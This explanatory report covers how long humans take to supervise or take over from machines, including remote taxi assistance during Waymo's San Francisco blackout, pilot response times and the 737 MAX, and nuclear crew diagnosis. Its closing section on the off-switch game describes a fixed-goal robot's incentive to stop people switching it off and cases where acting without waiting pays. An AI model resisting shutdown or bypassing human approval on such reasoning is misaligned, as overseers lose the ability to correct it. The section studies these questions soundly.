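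Checking too often is a bigger problem with several machines than with one. If each look takes 10 seconds, checking ten machines every two minutes takes 100 of every 120 seconds. Checking them every minute would take 100 seconds out of every 60, so some machines would go unchecked each minute. Ten seconds may also be too short, given how long drivers take to understand an unfamiliar traffic scene.

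### How many machines one person can handle

In 1980, Kamil Tulga and Sheridan studied how people divide their attention among competing tasks. Tasks appeared on a screen at random, each with a value and a deadline, and participants chose which to work on. As the load grew, they planned less far ahead. Once they could no longer keep up, they reported a lower workload, apparently because they had stopped trying to plan. How busy a supervisor feels may therefore be a poor warning of overload.

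A simpler approach is to calculate how many robots one person can operate, which Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich called fan-out in 2003. A common form of the calculation is

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the person needs to get it working again. If each machine can run for 20 minutes and then needs one minute of help, the fan-out, or the number of machines one person can supervise, is 21.

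This is an upper limit. The person can keep 21 such machines running only if each one needs help just as the person finishes with the previous one. If two need help at the same time, one has to wait.

In 2008, Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added waiting time to the calculation. A drone may wait while its operator gets used to a new situation and decides what to do, while other drones are ahead of it in the queue, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. Adding these waits to the interaction time gives

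fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Adding a hypothetical total wait of three minutes lowers the fan-out in the example from 21 to 6. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation of drones, predicted capacity fell by up to 67% when they included waiting times. Most of the waiting occurred because operators did not notice that a drone needed help. Predicted capacity still fell by 36% in a highly automated system where operators stepped in only for exceptions.

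### A queue of calls

Fan-out estimates how many machines a supervisor might manage, but not how long each one waits for help. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate that wait, for example when each machine needs help every 20 minutes on average and each request takes one minute on average to handle.

The simplest random-arrival model assumes that calls arrive independently and at a constant average rate, however many machines are already waiting. Call lengths follow an exponential distribution, with many short calls and a few long ones. One supervisor answers calls in the order they arrive, without breaks or lost time between calls. The model also assumes that these conditions last long enough for the queue to settle into a steady pattern.

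N machines make N/20 calls per minute, and the supervisor can handle one per minute. The formula is

mean time from call to resolution = 1 / (1 − N/20) minutes

With ten machines, the average call takes 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 minutes to resolve, and with sixteen it takes 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 minutes. A 60% larger fleet therefore makes the average call take two and a half times as long. The last column of the table drops one of the assumptions.

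| Machines | Supervisor busy | Mean time to resolution | Calls taking over 5 minutes | Mean time if waiting machines cannot call again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1.3 min | 2% | 1.2 min |
| 10 | 50% | 2.0 min | 8% | 1.6 min |
| 16 | 80% | 5.0 min | 37% | 2.6 min |
| 19 | 95% | 20 min | 78% | 3.4 min |
| 20 | 100% | no limit | – | 3.8 min |

The queue builds up well before the supervisor is fully occupied because calls sometimes arrive in clusters. With ten machines, the supervisor is free half the time and soon catches up, but with nineteen there is almost no free time to clear a backlog.

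The simple model overestimates waits for a small fleet whose machines stop while they wait. A stopped machine cannot make another call, so calls arrive more slowly as the queue grows. The last column allows for this by assuming that each machine runs for an average of 20 minutes after one call ends before making another. The simple model fits better if machines keep working while they wait and can call again, or if the fleet is so large that a few stopped machines barely change the rate of calls.

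The length of the calls matters too. If every call took exactly one minute, the simple model's means would fall from 2 to 1.5 minutes for ten machines and from 5 to 3 for sixteen. If getting used to each new scene instead adds 15 seconds to the average call, the mean for ten machines rises from 2 to 3.3 minutes. With sixteen machines, the supervisor then receives a full minute of work every minute and never catches up.

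These delays can make a veto useless. Suppose ten level 6 machines each allow two minutes for an objection. In the simple model, 37% of calls take longer than that to resolve, so in those cases the machine would act before the supervisor finished reviewing its proposal. The supervisor could shorten the queue by skipping proposals whose time had run out, but then nobody would have checked them.

Supervisors resolve problems faster when they share the machines. With seven supervisors for 112 machines, the ratio is still sixteen to one, but a machine has to wait only if all seven are busy. The mean time to resolution falls from 5 minutes to about 1.3.

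### When every machine calls at once

One person can supervise several machines because the machines usually need help at different times. An event that affects all of them, such as a storm or a software fault, removes this advantage.

Suppose ten machines need help at the same moment and each problem takes one minute to fix. The supervisor resolves the first after one minute and the last after ten, so the average time to resolution is 5.5 minutes. With sixteen machines, the average is 8.5 minutes and the last is resolved after sixteen. If the ten problems had arisen two minutes apart, the supervisor would have resolved each within one minute. Ten problems take ten minutes of work either way, but the supervisor cannot save free time from a quiet period for a busy one.

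A shared pool does not solve this problem. If all 112 machines call at once, each of the seven supervisors has sixteen calls to answer, and the average is again 8.5 minutes. Fleets with the same average number of calls can therefore need very different numbers of staff, depending on how often their machines need help at the same time.

One event can also cause further requests for help. Stanford CIS, a technology and law centre at Stanford Law School, observed that some stalled driverless taxis in San Francisco were blocking others. Assistants might have had to free the blocking taxis first, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately.

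### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's taxis stalled on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. The taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, but sometimes a taxi first requests confirmation from a remote assistant.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published within days, gives the company's first explanation. Waymo's taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed. Some taxis waited longer than usual for an answer and added to the congestion.

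Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a more detailed account in a filing on 30 January.

| Time on 20 December | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Waymo detects some dark signals, but its taxis have no notable trouble for the next few hours |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts returning taxis to depots because of power cuts at its own facilities |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests begin to far exceed the usual number, and answers slow down |
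| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its taxi service |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo taxis spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted under the commission's rules as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the taxi drove on by itself. After the others, people had to retrieve it.

City figures partly support this account. After a hearing in March 2026, SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported that people had retrieved taxis at least 63 times, or in just under 4% of the 1,593 stops. It also reported that over 1,500 Waymo taxis had stalled, but it probably confused stops with vehicles, because Waymo had only 829 taxis in the area. Each taxi stopped about twice on average.

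Waymo argues that the 1,593 stops overstate its effect on traffic, because some taxis were stuck in congestion or behind another stationary vehicle. This is plausible, but the company did not separate these stops from those at dark signals. The total also excludes waits shorter than two minutes. Neither account includes how many requests the taxis made or how long they waited for answers, so outsiders cannot check how much of the disruption the queue of requests caused. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long its stopped taxis had blocked traffic.

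In its filing, Waymo also told the commission little about the harm. It said that it could not speculate about the emergency services' experience and that it knew of two taxis that emergency staff had moved. According to SFCTA, at least three taxis got in the way of emergency crews. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and taxis blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

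### Seventy assistants for 3,000 taxis

Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. This may be enough on an ordinary day, because Waymo told Senator Markey that a request takes seconds on average and that the car usually resolves its question before an assistant answers.

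This could change in an emergency. If all 829 taxis had called at once and 70 assistants had each spent one minute on every call, the average taxi would have waited about six minutes for a resolution, and the last about twelve. This is not an estimate of what happened that evening, because the 829 taxis were not all there at the same time, the assistants also served other cities, and Waymo has not published its staffing level for December. Assistants can also answer only the types of request they are certified for.

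The taxis' behaviour at dark signals probably made the backlog worse. According to Waymo's filing, a taxi that requests confirmation waits until an assistant responds. These requests were therefore at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new. Such a rule causes little delay with a few dozen taxis, but the number of requests during a power cut grows with the fleet.

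Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. In Sheridan's terms, the company's planning and monitoring were more at fault than the individual interventions. The first signals went dark at noon, and almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the decision to suspend the service. But the line between management and software is not sharp, because the confirmation rule was part of the taxis' design.

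Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that managers can act sooner. It can also now notify its taxis that an area has a blackout, which reduces the number of confirmations they request. This second change removes some human checks, so its safety depends on how often those checks were preventing mistakes, which Waymo has not disclosed.

Remote staff can also give wrong answers. Senator Markey's office reports that every company in its investigation claimed its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. The office says a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo vehicle casts doubt on this claim. Staff who hurry to clear a backlog may also make more mistakes.

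### Preparing for unanswered calls

Mary Cummings, who directs a research centre at George Mason University, told Insurance Journal that the power cut showed a need to regulate remote assistance (*Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). Companies currently deal with overload in different ways.

Zoox, another driverless taxi company, told Senator Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are. If necessary, it brings in more staff, transfers work to another centre or reduces the number of taxis available. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a stuck taxi at up to 10 mph as a last resort. This clears the road sooner than sending someone to move the taxi, but it takes more staff time than answering a question.

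Aurora requires its lorries to remain safe if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the motorway. This fallback is the best protection when many calls arrive at once, because no company can bring in extra staff within a minute. It works less well on crowded city streets, because a taxi that cannot reach the kerb blocks the lane while it waits.

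## How long pilots and control-room operators need

Aviation and nuclear power regulators have written human response times into their rules. These range from one second for a pilot on approach to thirty minutes or more for a reactor crew. The times are longer when the person must first work out what is wrong than when they only have to carry out an instruction or a practised response.

### Obeying an instruction to climb or descend

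Airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft and warns the pilots in two stages. According to the ACAS II Bulletin (2016), a traffic advisory nominally comes 20 to 48 seconds before the two aircraft are closest, and tells the pilots to look for the other aircraft and prepare. A resolution advisory comes 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point and tells them what to do, such as climb, descend or level off.

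Under international guidance, a pilot should respond to the first resolution advisory within 5 seconds, then change vertical speed with an acceleration of a quarter of g. An advisory to descend requires a descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute, or 7.6 metres per second. Reaching that rate from level flight takes 7.6 / (0.25 × 9.8) = 3.1 seconds, so a pilot who takes the full 5 seconds to respond reaches it 8.1 seconds after the advisory.

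Many pilots do not comply with TCAS resolution advisories. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) compared each aircraft's vertical speed with the one its first advisory required. They used a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours.

| | After 8 s | After 12 s |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories assessed | 1,032 | 875 |
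| Followed correctly | 38% | 55% |
| Response too weak | 24% | 17% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 17% |
| Stronger than required | 5% | 11% |

The 8-second results slightly understate how well pilots responded, since even a model pilot would narrowly miss the target for a descent. The radar data also update only every four seconds, which makes the timing less precise. The share of "opposite" responses halves by 12 seconds, so some of them were probably aircraft still slowing an existing climb or descent.

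Extra time helped with only some instructions. Correct responses to "level off" rose from 43% at 8 seconds to 63% at 12, but correct responses to "climb" or "descend" rose only from 24% to 26%. The "climb" and "descend" figures may understate pilots' improvement. An advisory ends when the danger has passed, so those that last 12 seconds may include more of the cases in which the pilot did little.

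Slowness therefore cannot be the whole explanation. In an earlier survey that Michalski and Drozdowski cite, a significant number of pilots admitted that crews often do not follow advisories. The usual excuse is that pilots at low altitude can see the other aircraft, but compliance was also poor at high altitude. Most of the advisories were instructions to level off, typically issued because the aircraft was approaching its assigned altitude fast and another aircraft was at the next level. A pilot who was about to level off anyway may have seen no need to hurry. The study did not examine why pilots failed to comply, but aircraft passed farther apart vertically when they did comply.

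An instruction that requires no diagnosis is also easy to automate. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European air traffic research partnership, modelled automatic responses within 4 seconds and found that they made the system significantly safer at every rate of pilot compliance it assumed.

### Recognising an autopilot failure

When an autopilot fails, the pilot has to notice before responding. FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), guidance from the US aviation regulator on approving autopilots, splits the delay into two parts. Recognition time runs until a pilot flying on instruments could be expected to realise that action is necessary. Reaction time runs from then until the pilot starts to recover the aircraft. In tests of sudden failures, the recognition time should normally be at least 1 second. The reaction time depends on how closely the pilot is likely to be watching:

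| Phase of flight | Assumed reaction time after recognition |
|---|---|
| Climb, cruise, descent or holding | 3 s |
| Manoeuvring | 1 s |
| Approach | 1 s |
| Last part of the landing, for example below 80 feet | None |

Test pilots deliberately wait this long before they recover the aircraft, to show that an ordinary pilot who reacted this late could still recover it safely. Pilots can take much longer to recognize slow failures. The FAA accepts that a sideways drift in cruise "may go unrecognized for a significant period of time" unless the aircraft's bank angle sets off an alert.

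After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign regulators, looked for studies supporting these numbers. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found none. The 3-second figure goes back at least to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. In several FAA studies, private pilots took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. A NASA study found that working airline pilots also took substantially longer than the guidance assumes, even when they expected the event.

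The panel also objected to how manufacturers used the figures. A test pilot knows which failure is coming and how to respond, while an airline pilot on a routine flight expects no failure. Yet manufacturers seemed to treat 1 + 3 seconds as a prediction that any pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. They had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so they didn't have to show that one second was long enough.

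### The four seconds behind the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to counteract this. If either of two sensors showed the nose too high relative to the airflow while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS started again five seconds later if the sensor reading stayed high.

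Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond to a false MCAS activation in four seconds. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabiliser only about 1.1 degrees in that time, which the pilot could easily overcome. In the crashes, the first activation lasted 9 or 10 seconds, enough to move the stabiliser by about 2.5 degrees.

According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation board, Boeing also assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, immediately correct it and, if it continued, follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes cutting off power to the stabiliser motor. Boeing therefore classified a false activation as "major", two categories below "catastrophic".

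Boeing checked this with pilots in a simulator, but reproduced only the stabiliser movement and its direct effects. In the real failures, a faulty sensor also shook the captain's control column and produced warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Three crews met this combination:

| Flight | What the crew did |
|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the crash | Corrected several activations, cut off the motor, switched it on again, saw the problem return, cut it off for good and landed |
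| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | Corrected more than 20 activations in six minutes, but did not fully correct the last few; 189 people died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | Partly corrected the first activation, corrected the second and cut off the motor, but could not keep the nose up without sustained force; apparently switched the motor on again shortly before the crash; 157 people died |

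The Ethiopian captain began correcting about 12 seconds after the first activation started, three times as long as Boeing had assumed. The Lion Air 610 crew responded repeatedly, so speed was not their main difficulty. They kept treating the symptom and apparently never recognised that the fault called for the runaway stabiliser procedure. Each of their corrections would count as a successful first input by the measures used in driving research.

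The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses. It compared the crashes with the 2009 crash of Air France 447, whose crew received a series of failure messages that did not help them identify the blocked airspeed sensors. That aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the first sign of trouble.

Boeing had some warning. In a simulator test described in the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result catastrophic.

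Investigators still disagree about how much the Ethiopian crew contributed to the crash. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), Ethiopian investigators blamed Boeing alone in their final report, which American and French investigators criticised. Either way, a design that depends on a quick, correct response is unsafe if trained crews often fail to give one.

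A law that the US Congress passed in 2020 will require manufacturers of new airliners to use realistic pilot response times, supported by tests or analysis and by the scientific consensus. The requirement takes effect only after the FAA issues the related regulations. In 2021, the agency was starting to review research on how fast pilots respond to alerts (FAA slides, 2021). Two years later, *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), from GAMA, an association of aircraft manufacturers, still recommended that the industry develop a method for measuring realistic times. The document would let designers keep using standard figures if they validated them for the failure in question.

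### Acting when the pilot has not

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in a task or unconscious. A warning is of little use to an unconscious pilot, so the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over. It continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. When a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

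The system waits until the last moment because fighter pilots often fly low and dive on purpose. Air Combat Command, the US Air Force's fighter command, states that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. According to *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025), the recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or send it out of control, and the pilot must be able to intervene.

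A simplified example shows how much height a human response would cost. Suppose a fighter is diving at 30 degrees at 200 metres per second, and can pull up with a net acceleration of 4 g. It follows a curve of radius

r = v²/a = 200²/39.2 = 1,020 m

and loses this much height before it is level:

r × (1 − cos 30°) = 137 m

The aircraft is descending at 100 metres per second, so it would drop another 400 metres in the four seconds allowed for a pilot to respond. A system that waits for the pilot would have to sound its warning at 537 metres plus a safety margin, and pilots on low-level missions would hear it constantly. Auto GCAS does not need to intervene until about 137 metres plus the margin.

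Air Force Reserve Command describes a trainee F-16 pilot who lost consciousness in flight. His instructor radioed him several times to recover. When he came round, he was confused for about a second, saw the ground approaching and pulled up, but the automatic system had already started the recovery.

Published counts of the aircraft and pilots saved vary by date and source. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, has credited the system with saving 10 F-16s and 11 pilots since 2014. Another AFRL page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while the manufacturer's page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, gives 12 and 13. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s. These totals count successes, so judging the system fully would also require the number of unnecessary activations and the number of crashes it failed to prevent.

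AFRL also states that flying into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 deaths and that the system can prevent 98% of these accidents. The 98% figure is the system's expected capability, and a few dozen cases at most are too few to confirm it so precisely.

More air forces are adopting the technology. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy plans to fit it to its Super Hornets and Growlers. Israel has signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars for a system that will take control of an F-16 when it is about to crash, according to Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*.

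### Thirty minutes without the operators

Nuclear engineers design reactors so that automatic systems respond to an accident first, whereas in a fighter the pilot acts first and the machine steps in at the end. The reactor's automatic systems shut it down and start emergency cooling while the crew finds out what has happened.

Many countries require a nuclear plant to stay safe for a fixed period even if the crew does nothing. Germany's standard for reactor protection systems, KTA 3501, sets this period at 30 minutes. Such a rule gives "no credit for operator action", meaning that the safety analysis may not count on the crew acting, though the crew is free to do so. The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 sets a minimum for each type of event by adding the time needed for diagnosis to the time needed to carry out the actions. Some newer designs allow much longer. Westinghouse designed its AP1000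 reactor to cool itself for 72 hours after a design-basis accident without operator action.

These rules protect against a crew's inaction, but a crew can still cause harm by doing the wrong thing. In the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The emergency pumps started automatically, but within about five minutes the operators cut back the flow because they believed the system held too much water. They took about two hours and twenty minutes to close off the leaking valve.

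### Time-reliability curves

Some actions still depend on the crew, so risk analysts need to estimate how often the crew will act too late. A time-reliability curve gives the probability that a crew has not correctly diagnosed an event by a given time. The best-known curve is in Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*, which they wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1983.

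Swain and Guttmann measure time from a compelling signal that something is wrong, usually an alarm. They define diagnosis as finding the likely cause in enough detail to know which equipment to operate. The probabilities apply to the whole control-room team. The table gives their main estimates for a single event and the more pessimistic ones they offer for a rough first analysis.

| Time since the signal | No correct diagnosis yet | Uncertainty range | Rough analysis |
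|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Certain | – | Certain |
| 10 minutes | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 to certain | 1 in 2 |
| 20 minutes | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 60 minutes | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 330 | 1 in 1,000 |

Between 10 and 30 minutes, the main estimate follows a simple formula, with t in minutes:

P(no diagnosis by time t) = 10^(−t/10)

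Analysts first subtract the time needed to carry out the action from the time available. If a valve must be closed within 30 minutes and closing it takes 10, the crew has 20 minutes for diagnosis, and the estimated probability of failure is 1 in 100 instead of the 1 in 1,000 for a full 30 minutes. If a second event occurs at about the same time, its diagnosis curve shifts by ten minutes.

Following the handbook, analysts use the lower end of the uncertainty range for a well-known event that the crew has practised in a simulator and can readily recognise, and the upper end for an event that the crew's training did not cover. At 20 minutes, the estimate for an unfamiliar event is therefore a hundred times that for a rehearsed one.

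These numbers are mostly expert judgement, because Swain and Guttmann had very little data. Researchers also cannot easily confirm the low failure rates by experiment. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 crew in 1,000 fails, they would need about 3,000 simulator runs without a failure.

### What simulators have shown

A rival model from 1984, Human Cognitive Reliability, expressed time as a multiple of the median response time. It used separate curves for practised skill, rule-following and reasoning from knowledge. Its formulas predict that, at twice the median time, about 2% of crews will not yet have responded in a skilled task, 12% in a rule-based task and 19% in a knowledge-based task.

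The Electric Power Research Institute, the American utilities' research body, then tested this model with licensed crews in plant simulators. Measuring time relative to the median worked fairly well, and the crews' times had the same long tail of slow responses as drivers' takeover times. But the three kinds of behaviour did not predict how widely the times varied, so the institute replaced them with categories based on how the plant signals the need to act.

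A later international study at the Halden simulator in Norway tested the effect of diagnosis more directly. Fourteen licensed crews dealt with a ruptured steam-generator tube, which leaks radioactive water into the steam system. In the basic version, the usual signs were present, and 13 of the 14 crews isolated the damaged generator within the 20-minute limit. In the harder version, a broken steam line masked the rupture and the radiation readings that normally reveal it were missing. Only seven crews isolated the generator within that version's 25-minute limit.

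If isolating the generator takes five minutes (an assumed figure), Swain and Guttmann's main curve predicts that about 3% of crews would miss the first limit and 1% the second. In the first scenario, one crew in 14 was late, which is compatible with 3%. In the second, seven in 14 were late, far more than the predicted 1% or even the 10% at the upper end of the range. The researchers designed the second scenario to be difficult, so it is a poor guide to how often crews fail in general. It does show that elapsed time alone predicts failure poorly when the evidence is misleading.

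The curves also pay too little attention to crews that settle on a wrong explanation, as the operators at Three Mile Island did. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's newer method, IDHEAS, treats the two problems separately:

probability of failure = 1 − (1 − Pt)(1 − Pc)

Here Pt is the probability that the crew needs more time than it has, and Pc is the probability that it fails despite having enough time. If Pt is 1% and Pc is 5%, the total probability of failure is about 6%, and it would still be 5% with unlimited time. Analysts still use time-reliability curves, mainly for actions with tight deadlines, but they no longer consider time alone enough to predict whether a crew will succeed.

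### Instruction, recognition and diagnosis

The table compares the cases by what the person has to do.

| Task | Time in the rule or design | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Obey a collision-avoidance instruction | 5 s to respond | 38% flying it correctly after 8 s, 55% after 12 s |
| Recognise a sudden autopilot failure in cruise | 4 s in all | Airline pilots took substantially longer in a NASA study of abnormal events |
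| Identify false MCAS activation among other alerts | 4 s in all | First correction after about 12 s on the Ethiopian flight; the Lion Air 610 crew never cut off the motor |
| Diagnose a tube rupture with the usual signs | Often 30 min without operator action | 13 of 14 crews isolated it within 20 min |
| Diagnose a masked tube rupture | Often 30 min without operator action | 7 of 14 crews isolated it within 25 min |

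These cases differ in more than diagnosis. Reactor crews work through written procedures as a team. They also usually have minutes to spare, and people, including drivers, tend to take longer when they have more time. The two Halden scenarios give the cleanest comparison because the crews, plant and required action were the same, and only the difficulty of interpreting the evidence changed.

Designers can also put a task in the wrong category. Boeing treated a false MCAS activation as a failure that pilots had rehearsed and would recognise at once. But the crews had to diagnose an unfamiliar problem while the control column shook and the instruments disagreed. A reaction time from autopilot tests could not be used to predict how long that would take.

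## When a machine should wait for a human answer

The crew of a nuclear plant can have half an hour to find out what has gone wrong, but a diving fighter cannot wait four seconds for its pilot to respond. Most machines fall somewhere in between, and their designers have to judge whether a person's answer is worth waiting for. That depends on how good the person's decision would be, how good the machine's own decision would be, how likely an answer is to come in time, and what happens if none does.

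### Comparing human and machine errors

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a simple criterion for choosing between a person and a machine to detect failures. Both can miss a real failure or respond to one that isn't there. The designer estimates how often each makes these errors, how likely a failure is, and the value of right and wrong decisions, then chooses the one with the higher expected value.

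If only errors carry a cost, the designer can calculate, for the person and for the machine,

expected cost = p × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × false alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

where p is the probability of a failure. Whichever has the lower expected cost should do the job.

Suppose failures occur on 1% of occasions. A machine misses 1% of these failures and gives a false alarm on 2% of harmless occasions, while a person misses 20% and gives a false alarm on 0.5% (all figures are invented). The person is the better choice unless a miss is more than about 8 times as bad as a false alarm. If failures are ten times rarer, that threshold rises to about 79, because the machine still gives about as many extra false alarms but catches only a tenth as many extra failures.

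A late response counts as a miss. If the person recognises 80% of failures but responds in time to only two thirds of those, the effective miss rate is 47%. The dividing line in the original example then falls from about 8 to about 3. A short deadline therefore favours the machine even if the person's judgement is unchanged.

The result is only as accurate as the estimates used to calculate it, and human error rates for rare failures are hard to measure. For example, if a designer used the unsupported reaction times from the autopilot guidance in this formula, the answer would be precise but based on untested assumptions.

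### Who decides in an aborted take-off

A designer can use the comparison to assign a task to a person or a machine in advance, but the better choice can change within seconds. Inagaki shows this in *Adaptive Automation* (2003) with the example of an engine that fails while an aircraft accelerates along the runway.

The standard rule for an alert during take-off depends on a speed called V1, which varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions. Below V1 the pilot should abort the take-off, and from V1 onwards the pilot should take off and then make an emergency landing. The pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide and start to stop the aircraft.

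The alert may also be false. A burst tyre or a bird strike can produce symptoms like those of an engine failure, so the pilot may misread the situation or hesitate. Inagaki built a probability model that includes these possibilities, assigned losses to wrong and late decisions, and compared the expected losses after an alert sounds.

In this model, the pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1, because there is still time to spend a second checking whether the alert is false. The computer should have authority when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate because it is unclear whether the engine has failed. A second's delay at that point means the aircraft can no longer stop safely. Between these speeds, the better choice depends on the situation.

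Inagaki also considered helping the pilot decide faster. The message "Engine failure" means "stop" before V1 but "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it under pressure. According to the model, a pilot who keeps authority throughout needs a display that shows "Go" or "Abort" as well as the failure message. In later experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority could pass between the person and the computer.

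This conclusion conflicts with the principle of human-centred automation, under which a person must always keep final authority. Inagaki calls the principle reasonable but doubts that it is always best. He quotes William Rouse's argument that people who most need a machine's help often have the least attention to spare for requesting it.

Inagaki also gives a practical argument for the other side. Computers fail because of faulty hardware, software errors and bad data, so a pilot whose computer can take over has to monitor the computer as well as fly. The model also cannot predict how pilots would react to being overruled. A pilot who disagreed and fought the controls could make the outcome worse than either decision alone.

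### The off-switch game

In the take-off case, everyone agrees that the aircraft should end up safely on the ground, but in other cases a machine may be uncertain about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this uncertainty with a simple model of a robot and a human who can switch it off.

The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it does not know how much a particular action is worth to them. Call this value U, which is negative if the action would do harm. The robot has three options:

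| Robot's choice | If the human would allow the action | If the human would switch the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once, bypassing the human | U | U |
| Announce the action and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human who knows U allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. By waiting, the robot therefore gets the benefit of every good action and avoids the harm of every bad one. Its advantage over the next best option is

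Δ = the smaller of E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0) and E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0)

where E stands for an average and Pr for a probability. These are the benefit that the robot would lose by switching itself off and the harm that it would cause by always acting.

Suppose an action has a 90% chance of being worth 1 and a 10% chance of being worth −5. Acting at once is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for the human's answer is worth 0.9 on average, 0.5 more than acting at once, because the human blocks the action when it would do harm.

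If the human is rational, waiting never makes the robot worse off in this game, and it makes the robot strictly better off if the action could be either good or bad. This matters for safety because a robot that is uncertain about its goal has a reason to leave its off switch working, whereas many designs give a machine a fixed goal and so a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

The advantage shrinks if the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who allows an action with probability

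π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where a larger β means more random decisions. This human rarely gets an important decision wrong but often errs when little is at stake. In the example, waiting is worth 0.65 if β is 1, which still beats acting at once. If β is 5, waiting is worth only 0.36, and the robot does better to act. The paper gives the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

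If the robot's uncertainty about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting becomes

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

Here π′(U) is how steeply the chance of permission rises as the action gets better. A correction is a human decision that overrules the robot's best guess. Greater uncertainty and better human judgement both favour waiting. The term after the minus sign is the value the robot would lose if somebody pressed the switch at random.

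Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct. But they also found that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies produces less value for its user, and that this loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. Designers therefore cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible.

Later papers change the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any pattern of uncertainty and human error, and proves that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers a human with limited rationality, and notes that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain of what the human wants.

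Even a rational human may not know enough to decide well. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the example of an assistant that obtains code to delete some files. The code may work on only one version of the user's operating system. Only the user knows which version is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. The paper shows that always waiting for the user cannot be the assistant's best policy. Telling the user which version the code suits would help, but the user would then need time to read and understand the message.

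### Late and costly answers

The off-switch game's result that waiting never hurts depends on three assumptions: an action is worth the same whether the robot performs it at once or after getting permission, the human always answers, and asking carries no penalty.

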